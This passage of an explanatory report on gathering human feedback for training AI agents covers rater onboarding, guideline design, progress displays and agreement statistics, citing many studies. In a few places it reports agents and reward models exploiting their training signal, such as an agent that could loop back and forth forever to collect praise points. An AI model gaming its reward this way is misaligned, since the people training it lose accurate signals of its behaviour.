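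DeepMind reports that after the standard was split up, raters still disagreed over whether Sparrow had broken a rule, partly because some requirements were ambiguous and partly because raters often lacked the knowledge to check a statement.

### Examples and practice

*Uni-RLHF* contains one of the few direct tests of what examples add to written instructions. The task was to compare clips of a simulated car turning left at a junction. A car that reached the finish beat one that didn't, and a car that crashed or left the road lost to one that hadn't. If neither rule settled the matter, the faster car won. Experts labelled 300 clips, and crowdworkers then labelled clips under three conditions:

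- **Description only.** Workers read the rules.
- **With examples.** Workers also saw five comparisons that the experts had answered and explained in detail.
- **With examples and a filter.** The researchers also discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on a small set of items with expert answers.

Each addition significantly improved accuracy, and the final labels matched the experts' 98% of the time.

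The gain from examples is more useful for onboarding than the gain from filtering, because filtering can raise average accuracy without teaching raters anything. Suppose eight raters in ten are right 95% of the time and the other two are guessing. Their average accuracy is 86%, and removing the two guessers raises it to 95%. The test was small, with five groups of labels per condition, and if the same people worked through the conditions in order, some of the gain may have come from practice. Examples may help less when the standard is vaguer than "the car that finishes wins".

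The crowdworkers' labels were good enough to train on. On the left-turn task, cars trained on them succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 52% for cars trained on simulated labels and 53% for cars trained on a hand-written reward. Averaged over three driving tasks, cars trained on crowd labels and on the hand-written reward performed about equally well, at 71% and 70%.

Examples need to cover failures as well as successes, because early in training nearly every clip is a failure. Muslimani and Taylor prepared 16 people to teach a simulated pole to swing up and balance. Each participant read the instructions with a researcher, watched clips of successful and unsuccessful behaviour, asked questions and completed a practice round. The instructions explained how to compare two failures. A pole that had swung higher was better even if neither was close to balancing, and a pole spinning rapidly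 in full circles was usually worse than one that barely moved. Twelve of the 16 worked or studied in AI, so the study doesn't show whether this preparation would be enough for novices, who would need such advice even more.

The choice of examples can also bias raters. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues note in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that guidelines generally improve data quality, but that the first examples people see may anchor their later judgements. They also describe a contrast effect, in which an item looks worse after a very good one. If every good example is outstanding, raters may be too harsh on ordinary behaviour, so the set should include a merely acceptable one.

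Practice shows the developer what raters have misunderstood. Raters learn the rule more easily when a correction gives the reason, as in "The left car wins because the right one crossed the kerb", than when it says only "Wrong, the answer is left". If many raters miss the same item, the instructions are probably at fault. Yuan and colleagues looked for common problems during labelling and revised their task descriptions to fix them. A researcher in the room can clear up a misunderstanding at once, and OpenAI used a shared chat room to do the same for its remote contractors.

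### Detailed or minimal guidelines

Detailed guidelines help raters give the same answer, but that answer is partly the developer's opinion, even when the task is judging how a robot walks. Suppose one robot has covered more ground but is about to fall, while another is walking slowly and steadily. Raters following the 2017 instructions for the Walker robot would choose the first, because distance to the right is the top criterion. Raters following the *Uni-RLHF* instructions for the same kind of robot would choose the second, because a robot that is about to fall ranks below one walking normally, however far it has gone. Both groups could follow their instructions perfectly and still train robots that move differently.

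How much a team defines for raters matters more when the subject is offensive speech or political advice. A team that defines every term will learn how well raters apply its definitions but very little about what they think. In 2022, Anthropic gave its workers little guidance beyond "lying isn't helpful". It asked them to choose the more "helpful and honest" reply, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke the model. The researchers hoped that varied opinions from many people would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

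This has two problems as a way of capturing the public's views. First, only about 20 people supplied most of the early data, and the researchers had chosen them partly for their writing. Second, vague terms produce errors that have nothing to do with values. Anthropic's largest reward model learned from the crowdworkers' choices, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. If the workers had consistently held a different view, the model should have learned it. The result suggests that some of their disagreement with the researchers was random error, which the model averaged out.

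A screening test can bring the developer's views into the data even when the instructions are short. OpenAI's screening favoured people who agreed with its researchers about which text was sensitive. Anyone from a community that takes offence at different things would have been more likely to fail, however carefully they judged. A developer that wrote one line of instructions but admitted only raters who agreed with its staff could end up with much the same data as if it had given raters a thirty-page manual.

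*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends choosing the raters' role separately for each dimension of the work, and the same approach can guide the entrance test. The instructions should be detailed about questions with a right answer, such as whether a robot dropped a cup, and the test should cover only those. Where the developer wants raters' own opinions, a pass mark would defeat the purpose of asking for them. If the developer wants to impose a view, such as refusing certain requests, it should say so in the instructions and not treat the resulting agreement as evidence of what people want.

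A developer can run a small experiment to measure how much the guidelines change people's answers. A random tenth of new recruits judge 20 pairs before reading the guidelines, and their answers are stored separately. If they already agree with the trained raters, the guidelines are mostly clarifying details. If they consistently prefer the opposite, the guidelines are replacing the recruits' own opinion, and the developer should decide whether it intended that.

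### A ten-minute onboarding for one task

This example is for novices who will compare videos of a robot arm putting a mug on a kitchen shelf. Each video shows a whole attempt and lasts up to eight seconds. The procedure combines the methods above with some judgement calls, so a team should pilot it before relying on it.

In a one-minute screening, the person watches one video and answers two questions: "What did the robot pick up?" and "Where was it at the end?" This checks that the video plays properly and that the person can follow it. Raters don't need tests of reflexes or spatial skill, because they can replay the videos.

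**Instructions (two minutes).** The screen shows this text:

> You will see two videos of a robot arm trying to put a mug on a shelf. Choose the better attempt, using only what you see in the videos. If only one mug is standing on the shelf at the end, choose that attempt. If both or neither are standing there, and only one robot dropped its mug or knocked something over, choose the other robot. If you still can't decide, choose the robot you would rather have in your kitchen. We want your opinion here, so there is no wrong answer, and you can press "about the same" if you have no preference. Press "can't tell" if you couldn't see something you needed to see. You can replay the videos as often as you like.

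Success ranks above avoiding accidents because an arm that never moves can't knock anything over. If the order were reversed, a motionless arm would rank above one that delivered the mug but tipped over a glass, and training might produce a robot that does nothing. A developer who thinks a broken glass is worse than an undelivered mug could reasonably choose the reverse order, but would then need another way to discourage standing still.

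**Two examples (one minute).** Each pair plays once, followed by the answer and the reason:

- The left robot slowly stands its mug on the shelf. The right robot is quicker, but its mug falls on its side. *Left is better, because only the left mug is standing. Speed doesn't matter here.*
- Both mugs end up standing. The left robot moves smoothly but knocks over a glass. The right robot is jerky but causes no accidents. *Right is better. Rule 1 doesn't decide it, so the accident does.*

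**Five practice items (two and a half minutes).** The rater answers each item and then sees the explanation:

| Left video | Right video | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug stands on the shelf, but a glass falls over | Arm never moves | Left | Rule 1 comes before rule 2. |
| Arm drops the mug halfway | Arm stops halfway, still holding the mug | Right | Neither mug reaches the shelf, and only the left robot drops one. |
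| Mug stands on the shelf after the arm brushes a glass, which stays up | Mug stands on the shelf, but a glass falls over | Left | Touching something isn't an accident unless it falls over. |
| Mug stands on the shelf; quick movement, no accidents | Mug stands on the shelf; slow, gentle movement, no accidents | Left, right or "about the same" | Rule 3 applies, so the choice is yours. |
| Mug stands on the shelf | Arm hides the mug at the end | "Can't tell" | You can't see whether the right mug is standing. |

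In the two-and-a-half-minute test, the rater judges ten new pairs without corrections. Rule 1 or rule 2 decides every pair, so nobody can fail for having an unusual opinion. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, people took about 12 seconds to compare clips of similar length, so ten pairs should take about two minutes. Three colleagues judge each pair separately beforehand, and a pair stays in the test only if all three agree.

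The pass mark is eight out of ten. Anyone who falls short sees the explanations and can try once more with ten different pairs, which takes them past the ten minutes. The table shows why the five practice items alone would make a poor test. It gives the chance of passing for people with different levels of accuracy, assuming that every pair is equally hard:

| Rater's accuracy | Four out of five | Eight out of ten | Eight out of ten, with a second try |
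|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 19% | 5% | 11% |
| 70% | 53% | 38% | 62% |
| 90% | 92% | 93% | Over 99% |

Nearly one guesser in five passes a five-item test. A ten-item test keeps most guessers out and admits almost everyone who is accurate, but many mediocre raters still pass, so the developer has to keep checking raters' work after admitting them.

The test must also expose people who follow the wrong rule, as the practice pairs did in the delivery-vehicle experiments. The quicker robot and the video on the left should therefore each be the correct answer only five times, so that nobody can pass by always choosing the quicker robot or always choosing the left video.

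**Questions (one minute).** The rater sees any mistakes they made, can ask a question and then starts work. People should be paid for the ten minutes whether or not they pass.

### When to use experts

Onboarding can teach raters a standard but not a whole subject. The rule "Choose the answer with the correct drug dose" is clear but useless to a rater who doesn't know the dose. Anthropic didn't expect its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

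The reward model trained on their choices could be fooled in a similar way. The researchers wrote a test with two replies to a question about US presidential elections. One said it didn't know the answer, and the other gave a long, confident explanation containing mistakes, such as putting the number of electors at 270 instead of 538. The model strongly preferred the second reply. The case was extreme because a person had written both replies and the model had trained only on machine-written ones, but a model still can't learn to avoid such mistakes from raters who are unable to spot them.

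Sometimes a narrower question lets novices do part of an expert's job. DeepMind showed raters an answer from its chatbot Sparrow beside an excerpt from a web page and asked whether the excerpt supported the answer. Raters can often judge this without knowing anything about the subject. But the excerpt may be wrong, so their judgments measure whether Sparrow used its source faithfully, not whether its claim is true.

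A developer can find out whether a task needs experts by putting a few novices through the full onboarding and asking them to explain their wrong answers. If a novice misquotes a rule, the instructions need to be better. A novice who quotes the rule correctly but can't tell which answer satisfies it lacks knowledge that ten minutes of practice won't supply. In that case, experts can judge accuracy while novices judge clarity and tone, so the developer pays experts only for the work that needs them. If the experts can't agree on the answers, the developer has no basis for a pass mark and should treat the question as a matter of opinion or stop asking it.

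## Showing raters what the agent has learned

Raters keep learning after onboarding. As their ratings change the agent, they watch how it responds, form a view of how it learns, and change how they rate it. What the screen shows about the agent's progress therefore affects the feedback they give next.

### People steer as well as judge

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Players dragged the mouse up to send praise and down for criticism, and could click on an object to show what the message was about. The instructions described all these messages as feedback, and the algorithm applied each one to what the robot had just done.

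Many players used the object messages to suggest what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it was still empty on the shelf. If a player praises the bowl to mean "use this next" just after the robot has put the eggs in the wrong place, the algorithm learns that misplacing the eggs was good.

On average, 70% of a player's messages were praise. Most players praised more than they criticised even in the first quarter of the session, when the robot was still doing badly. Some believed it would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that people gave up on criticism because the robot didn't visibly react to it. A later version of the robot reversed its last action after criticism, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up. Thomaz (2006) reports in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* that treating praise and criticism differently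 can make learning more efficient and robust.

The players also adapted to what they saw. They sent more messages per action as the session went on, and said in interviews that they had noticed their feedback was helping. Many stopped using the object messages, which had no special effect on the robot.

In a follow-up also called *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave players a separate control for guidance. Players could right-click an object to tell the robot to choose its next action from those involving that object. With this control, robots trained by non-experts failed less often and baked their first cake sooner. Some of the gain must come from the extra information, since right-clicking the bowl rules out most of the wrong actions.

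Thomaz then made the robot show which actions it was choosing between. Before acting, it looked for one second at the object involved in each of its best options, so it took longer to act when it had more of them. In an online version of the game, players who saw this gave 48% of their guidance when the robot had three or more options and needed more help, compared with 36% for players who didn't see it.

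The robot's gaze also made it wait longer when it was undecided, which gave players more time to respond. The comparison therefore can't show whether the timing of their guidance changed because they had more time or because they understood the robot better. It also measured only when people gave guidance, so it doesn't show whether the robot learned faster.

People also want to see that the agent has taken their advice. In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues had two groups of novices, 24 and 30 people, guide agents through a maze with the arrow keys. People found an agent that followed advice only 60% of the time much more frustrating than the others and rated it less intelligent. Another agent waited two seconds before obeying. The researchers recommend a short delay because it can improve the teacher's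 experience, but when the maze contained water hazards, this agent did worse than one that obeyed at once. A tool can avoid that problem by acknowledging the key press immediately, whatever the agent does next.

### Praise that depends on current skill

A rater who sees an agent improve may also start to expect more of it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this by asking Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. After each step, workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

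The researchers had in fact programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. For two rounds it crossed the forbidden squares, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the detour. People who had seen the dog cross the forbidden squares praised its first step, with an average rating of 9.8. Those who had seen it take the detour or the best route punished the same step, with average ratings of −18.3 and −10.8 respectively.

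Current skill may not fully explain the ratings. If people rated only improvement, a dog that repeated its detour should have scored about zero, but it received the lowest average rating. Its trainers may have been punishing it for ignoring two rounds of feedback.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of rating with the advantage function:

advantage = value of the action − average value of what the agent currently does

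Suppose crossing the forbidden squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. A beginner crosses the squares 90% of the time and takes the detour 10% of the time, so its average is 0.6. The detour is 5.4 better than that. The ratings change as the agent improves:

| Agent's current habits | Average value | Rating for the detour | Rating for the best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% forbidden squares, 10% detour | 0.6 | +5.4 | +9.4 |
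| 10% forbidden squares, 80% detour, 10% best route | 5.8 | +0.2 | +4.2 |
| 10% detour, 90% best route | 9.6 | −3.6 | +0.4 |

A method such as TAMER treats these ratings as a fixed reward. Suppose an agent trained this way has learned the first row's ratings and now takes the best route, which the trainer rates only 0.4. If each rating corrects a fifth of the error, the agent's prediction for the best route falls from 9.4 to 7.6, then 6.2, then 5.0. Its prediction for the detour is still 5.4, so it goes back to the detour even though all three ratings were praise. One criticism of −3.6 lowers the detour's prediction to 3.6 and sends the agent back to the best route, but after two more mild praises it returns to the detour.

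If an agent adds up praise as if it were points, it can also lose its incentive to finish the task. Over-generous ratings could have the same effect in GUIDE's maze. In a simulation by MacGlashan and colleagues, an agent received 1 point for each correct step and 5 for reaching the goal. With the simulation's small discount on future points, stepping back and forward forever would be worth about 50 points.

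COACH, the method that MacGlashan and colleagues designed for such feedback, uses each rating to change the policy directly:

change in policy = learning rate × rating × direction that makes the action more likely

A rating of 0.4 makes the agent slightly more likely to take the best route, and a rating of zero changes nothing. So trainers can praise the agent less as it improves without undoing what it has learned.

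In simulations where feedback followed the advantage function, COACH learned best, while 29% of TAMER runs never reached the goal in 100 attempts. When feedback depended only on the action, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. The right method therefore depends on how people rate. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) note in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that this can vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions.

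A real wheeled robot also learned five behaviours with COACH in under two minutes each, but its trainer was one of the researchers. The trainer had buttons for −1, +1 and +4, and the +4 button also rewarded a much longer stretch of earlier actions. With the paper's settings, credit halved for about every half second back in time from a small rating, and for about every four minutes back from the large one. A novice would need to know about this difference before pressing +4.

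*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH settles on a stable policy if ratings equal the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour. But raters have to estimate that average from the attempts they have watched. Raters who happen to see three bad attempts in a row may think the agent is worse than it is and praise a mediocre action. A small, regularly updated sample of typical attempts would give them a fairer baseline.

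Comparisons largely avoid the problem. The best route scores 4 points more than the detour in every row of the table, because the changing average cancels out. A developer who needs single ratings can test for the effect by showing some raters a clip after good attempts and other raters the same clip after bad ones. If the ratings differ, the developer can use a method like COACH or correct the shift statistically afterwards.

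### Progress displays

*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement While Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment on what happens when trainers can see the agent's progress. In the experiment, 51 people trained TAMER agents. One display showed how well the agent was performing, and another showed how uncertain it was about its actions.

Both displays led people to train for longer and give more feedback. The uncertainty display produced the most feedback, but agents trained with it did worse. Only the performance display produced better agents. A simulation by the researchers suggests this may be because people give poor feedback simply to lower the displayed uncertainty. Wrong ratings can also make an agent more certain, so lower uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean better behaviour.

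Li and colleagues sum this up with the management saying "you get what you measure", which also applies to the performance display. The display helped because it showed the same number the researchers used to judge the agents. If the Enduro raters in the 2017 experiment had been watching the game's score, they might have stopped rewarding the progress that didn't raise it.

Thomaz's robot also showed its uncertainty, apparently with better results. This may be because it looked at particular objects, which showed players where it needed help, whereas an overall level of uncertainty gives people a number to reduce. No study has compared the two approaches directly.

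### Judging whether an update helped

People who see an agent change may still be unable to tell whether it has improved. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested this with 280 people recruited on Prolific. Their agent moved around a board collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava, and participants knew how many points each was worth. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the software picked the ready-made policy that best matched their corrections.

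One group only received a notice that the agent had changed. The other three groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. Depending on the group, raters saw both versions on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

Updates to the notice-only group's agents improved performance on the corrected board 74% of the time, but across a set of 18 boards only 65% of the time. When an update failed to help overall, as about a third did, people who saw the most different board correctly kept the old version 72.7% of the time. People who saw the corrected board did so only 42.0% of the time, although the researchers had told everyone that updates could make the agent worse.

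The corrected board was better for choices about that board alone. When an update had helped, people who saw this board chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the most different one. They also felt they could see more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55 out of 7). The two groups were almost equally satisfied overall, so researchers could not have used a satisfaction survey to tell which display led to better decisions.

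The main difficulty in copying this design is that the software used the true score to find the board where the two versions differed most. Without a score, the software could look for the situation where they act most differently, but some differences in behavior don't matter. The agent also switched between ready-made policies, whose differences may be easier to see than those from a small training update.

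People had similar trouble predicting performance in new situations in *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026). Its 34 participants, 29 of whom had little or no experience of developing AI, taught an agent to drive in a racing game. They demonstrated driving instead of rating it, but they worked in rounds that would also suit a rating tool:

1. The participant drove with a gamepad and could add instructions such as "slow down before turns".
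2. A language model turned the instructions into a small program that set out which features of the road should affect steering and speed.
3. Training adjusted the numbers in that program to match the demonstrations.
4. The screen described the agent's strategy in plain English.
5. The participant tested the agent from any starting point on the track, then added or removed instructions and demonstrations, or stopped.

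Half the participants used this system, and the other half trained an ordinary neural network with demonstrations alone. The two groups' final agents drove about equally fast on the training track, but the *InterPReT* group used 44% less demonstration data. Its agents were also faster on new tracks. Within this group, average speed rose by about 1.2 points with each newly trained version, and the typical final speed was about 50.

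Some participants borrowed words from the strategy description. One description used a variable called "border" to mark sharp corners, and a participant then told the agent to accelerate when "border" was below 0.4. Plain-English summaries can therefore let people make precise corrections without writing code.

The study doesn't show how much the summary helped, because no group used the system without it. Each round also added data or instructions, so agents might have improved even if participants had seen nothing. Although the *InterPReT* agents were better on new tracks, their trainers did not have significantly higher expectations for those tracks than the other group did. Participants had tested their agents on only one track. A tool meant to help people judge how an agent will perform in new situations has to show them the agent in more than one situation.

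### Knowing that an answer trains an AI

People may also change their behaviour before they see any effect on the agent. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to play the game.

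WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports five experiments with about 200 to 300 people each. Participants who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this cost them money. The difference persisted after the researchers told participants that their decisions no longer trained anything. The team had reported a similar willingness to give up money in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*.

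Whether this is a problem depends on what the developer wants to learn. If the developer wants an AI that treats people fairly, the answers people give when teaching it may be more useful than their ordinary choices. If the developer wants to predict what people will accept, those answers overstate how often people reject bad offers. The experiments tested choices with money at stake, so they don't show how much knowing that one is teaching an AI would change ratings of a robot or a chatbot.

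It is better to give all raters the same explanation of the purpose and store its wording with the data. Hiding the purpose would be dishonest, and paid raters usually know it anyway. The explanation's effect can last, so a developer who wants to compare informed and uninformed raters should use separate groups instead of telling the same people halfway through.

### What to show during and after a session

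Progress displays keep raters working and can help them correct mistakes, but the extra feedback is useful only if raters are still judging the agent's behaviour. The safest displays show what the agent does. A single number is riskier because raters can try to raise it, particularly if their own ratings feed into it. Average predicted reward is therefore a poor choice, since it can rise when the reward model starts giving the same behaviour higher scores.

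During the session, a live training tool should confirm each rating at once and mark the moment it applied to. If raters want to suggest the next action, they need a separate control whose input the training method can use. The tool can show which options the agent is considering, but it shouldn't make lowering the agent's uncertainty a goal for raters, for example by showing it as a bar to empty. Raters who compare clips need to see less. The tool can show them a few of the agent's recent attempts, including failures, between blocks of questions, but it shouldn't show a running score while they are choosing.

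**After the session**, raters should see the old and new versions side by side. For the robot that puts mugs on a shelf, the tool could show three pairs of videos:

- **A kitchen from the session.** This lets raters see what their feedback changed.
- **The kitchen where the two versions behave most differently.** The software can run both versions in, say, 50 simulated kitchens and look first for those where only one version delivers the mug or knocks something over.
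- **A kitchen picked at random.** This reminds raters that the second pair is an unusual case.

The screen should show raters how the system chose each pair and warn them that the new version may be worse. It should hide which version is which until raters have chosen, because people tend to assume that an update has helped. Raters also need a button for keeping the old version and another for "can't tell".

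The interface can show success rates across all 50 kitchens after that choice. If the new version delivers the mug in 35 kitchens and the old one did so in 30, raters learn that their work may be helping, without having a number to aim for while they rate. The developer should decide whether to keep the update by testing it in a different set of kitchens, one that neither the raters nor the training has adapted to.

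For language models, the same approach could mean showing raters old and new answers to a few prompts at the start of each batch. None of these studies tested this, and raters can learn little about a model that handles millions of different requests from one pair of answers. But they would at least see some effect of their work, which the usual delay of several weeks otherwise hides.

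## Measuring and repairing inconsistent feedback

Even well-prepared raters contradict themselves, disagree with one another and make mistakes. A developer can measure all three during collection, while there is still time to change the question or the display. Each needs its own measure, because a rater can be consistent and still be wrong.

### Consistency, agreement and accuracy

Self-consistency is how often a rater gives the same judgement when shown the same item again. It can be low for judgements of text. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten people who repeated their comparisons of answers to their own questions picked the same side only 68% of the time overall. Developers therefore can't expect near-perfect consistency from raters who are judging answers to other people's questions.

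Raters can be inconsistent for reasons other than carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PRISM, a public set of chatbot ratings, and found 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that 25 of these concerned content on which nobody would have a stable preference. For example, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 cases could fairly be judged in more than one way. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Leaving greetings out of the rating queue would solve the first problem, but raters would still be inconsistent on answers that can fairly be judged in several ways.

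Agreement rate is how often two raters give the same judgement on an item, and label accuracy is how often a rater matches a reference answer. Accuracy is more useful if the reference is right, but many questions about taste or values have no reference answer.

All three are rough when they come from one short session. A rater who repeats eight of ten answers could have a true self-consistency rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. A tool should therefore combine each person's results from several sessions before anyone acts on them.

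### Correcting for chance

Two raters who click "good" most of the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people judge 100 clips of a robot that usually succeeds:

| | Rater B: good | Rater B: bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: good** | 84 | 6 |
| **Rater A: bad** | 6 | 4 |

The two raters agree on 88 of the 100 clips, and each calls 90 of them good. If they clicked at random in those proportions, both would click "good" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and "bad" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. The low value reflects a real weakness, since both raters called only four clips bad out of the 16 that at least one of them did. If the robot had failed half the time, and both raters had called 44 clips good and 44 bad and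 split evenly on the other 12, they would still agree on 88 clips, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76.

Kappa can also mislead when one answer dominates. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator approved all 200 pairs of test items and the other approved 199. Chance agreement was 99.5%, the same as observed agreement, so kappa was 0. The annotators had done nothing wrong, but one disputed pair was too little evidence to show whether they would agree on which pairs to reject. It is best to report kappa, the agreement rate and the table of counts together.

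Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing answers. For both, 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. When raters choose between A and B shown in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate, minus one.

### How often raters of language models agree

Published agreement rates have changed little in six years. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's contractors agreed on 72% of comparisons between summaries. The screened contractors in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) agreed 72.6% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time (kappa = 0.43).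 Raters may still have improved, because the tasks differ and models now write much longer and better answers than they did in 2020.

Agreement also varies by subject. Kappa for the research reports was 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts. Agreement among non-experts can be lower still. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers rated chatbot answers, and alpha between each person's scores and the average of the others' was only 0.32.

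Ties account for much of the disagreement between annotators in recent studies. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (November 2026) reports an alpha of 0.47 among five annotators who compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one person chose a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, kappa averaged 0.68. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) found a similar pattern for images. Annotators agreed 83.8% of the time when both picked a winner, but kappa was 0.49 with ties counted. People also differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), some annotators never called one, while one annotator called a tie in about a quarter of pairs. The instructions should therefore explain how close two items have to be to count as a tie.

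Some much higher agreement figures come from filtering. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators to compare each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3, with no zero. Before filtering, kappa was 0.49, weighted to count large disagreements more heavily. The researchers then kept the three most similar ratings for each task and dropped tasks where those three spanned more than two points. Kappa rose to 0.84, and to 0.88 after they also dropped tasks whose ratings averaged zero. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 0.89 after similar filtering.

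The filter can produce such numbers almost by itself. If three raters clicked at random, the tasks that passed would have a weighted kappa of about 0.83. With five random raters, every task would pass, because at least three of them must choose ratings on the same side of the scale, within two points of one another. The raw score of 0.49 shows that the real annotators weren't guessing, and it is a better guide than the filtered figure to what another project should expect from its raters.

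### Shared bias and honest disagreement

High agreement can come from a shared mistake. Suppose the better answer is the shorter one in 30 pairs out of 100, and every rater always picks the longer one. The raters agree on every pair, give the same answers when asked again and have a kappa of 1, but their accuracy is only 70%. Kappa misses the problem because it corrects only for agreement due to chance. Detecting such a bias requires items with known answers on which the suspected bias leads to the wrong choice.

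Low agreement may reflect sincere differences in judgment. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), a chatbot said it wouldn't call itself a supporter of Black Lives Matter and wished the movement were less confrontational. One annotator called the reply harmful and another found it acceptable, and neither had misread it. Matching totals can hide a lot of this disagreement about individual items. Across 400 items, the two rounds of annotation produced almost the same totals, such as 184 and 183 unhelpful replies, but kappa was only 0.50.

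People can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. *BeaverTails* (2023) had to discard a large portion of its rankings because researchers and annotators did not agree on what "harmless" meant. Agreement rose by about 15% after the project changed its annotation scheme. In the 2020 summary project, researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 95% of the time on those they had discussed, though discussion can produce agreement by persuading people as well as by correcting their mistakes.

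Comparing self-consistency with agreement helps separate these causes. If two raters hold the same view and each makes occasional random slips, they should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with themselves. Self-consistency of 90% with agreement of 60% points to a lasting difference, either in what the raters value or in how they read the question. Asking a few of them to explain their choices usually shows which. If both measures are near 60%, the options are probably too close in quality to tell apart, or the raters have no real view. The comparison works only if raters have forgotten their first answers, because remembering them inflates self-consistency.

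### Checks to run during collection

Raters should see repeated items after a long gap and with the sides swapped. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this when annotators rated how similar two answers were, and they gave exactly the same overall score in 16 of 24 repeats. Repeats need no reference answer, so they also work for matters of opinion. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) found that repeats can be a better way to monitor effort than comparison with an expert's answers, especially on pairs that divide people evenly, where disagreeing with the expert is weak evidence of low effort. But repeats can't detect a rater who makes the same mistake every time.

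Repeats can also reveal drift in raters' standards. In most batches of the 2020 project, the researchers included comparisons between summaries from one fixed model and summaries written by people, and tracked how often raters preferred each. The rate stayed roughly constant. A fixed set is even more useful in live training, where the agent changes during the session and may earn higher scores by improving. If scores for the same old clips rise, the rater's standard has moved.

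Items with known answers catch guessing and some shared biases. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested two kinds on 90 Prolific raters. Hidden items looked like any other pair but had a clear winner, while instructed items contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Raters who got every hidden item right were more accurate on the rest of the work than those who missed one. This gap was smaller for the instructed items, which are easy to spot.

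To find hidden test items with little effort, the researchers took the pairs for which an existing reward model's predictions were most certain. On most of the datasets they tried, the model matched human choices for more than 90% of these pairs. They suggest that experts then check the candidates, which is essential because raters could otherwise score well by sharing the model's biases. Even good items of this kind are easy, so a rater can pass them all and still lack the knowledge to judge close pairs.

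A cutoff of 15 correct out of 20 items with known answers lets through about 2% of raters who guess and 99% of those who are right 90% of the time. If one item in 20 has a known answer, as in *Reward Lightning* (2026), a rater has to make 400 judgements to complete 20 of these items. One in ten is better for short projects. The tool also needs a large supply of known-answer items, because raters can recognise and share a small set.

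Very short response times reveal the crudest guessing. Nobody can compare two eight-second videos in three seconds, so the minimum acceptable time should depend on the length of the items. Above that minimum, response time is a poor measure of care, because people answer quickly when the choice is obvious, and a slow answer may come from someone who left the room.

Attention questions test whether raters are reading at all. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), three of every 30 posts contained an instruction to choose a particular label, and the researchers excluded people who failed two of the three. Both AIs and attentive raters with poor judgement pass this kind of check.

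As a starting point, a block of 200 judgements could include 10 repeats, 20 items with known answers and 20 that every rater sees. OpenAI drew 10% to 20% of each contractor's work from a shared pool and showed contractors their disagreements to help them improve. Excluding workers with poorer agreement didn't improve the reward model, and excluding low-confidence answers made it worse. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters in one dataset scored content 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half did. Removing the less consistent raters would therefore raise the average harm score as well as reduce noise.

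### Signs that a crowdworker is using an AI

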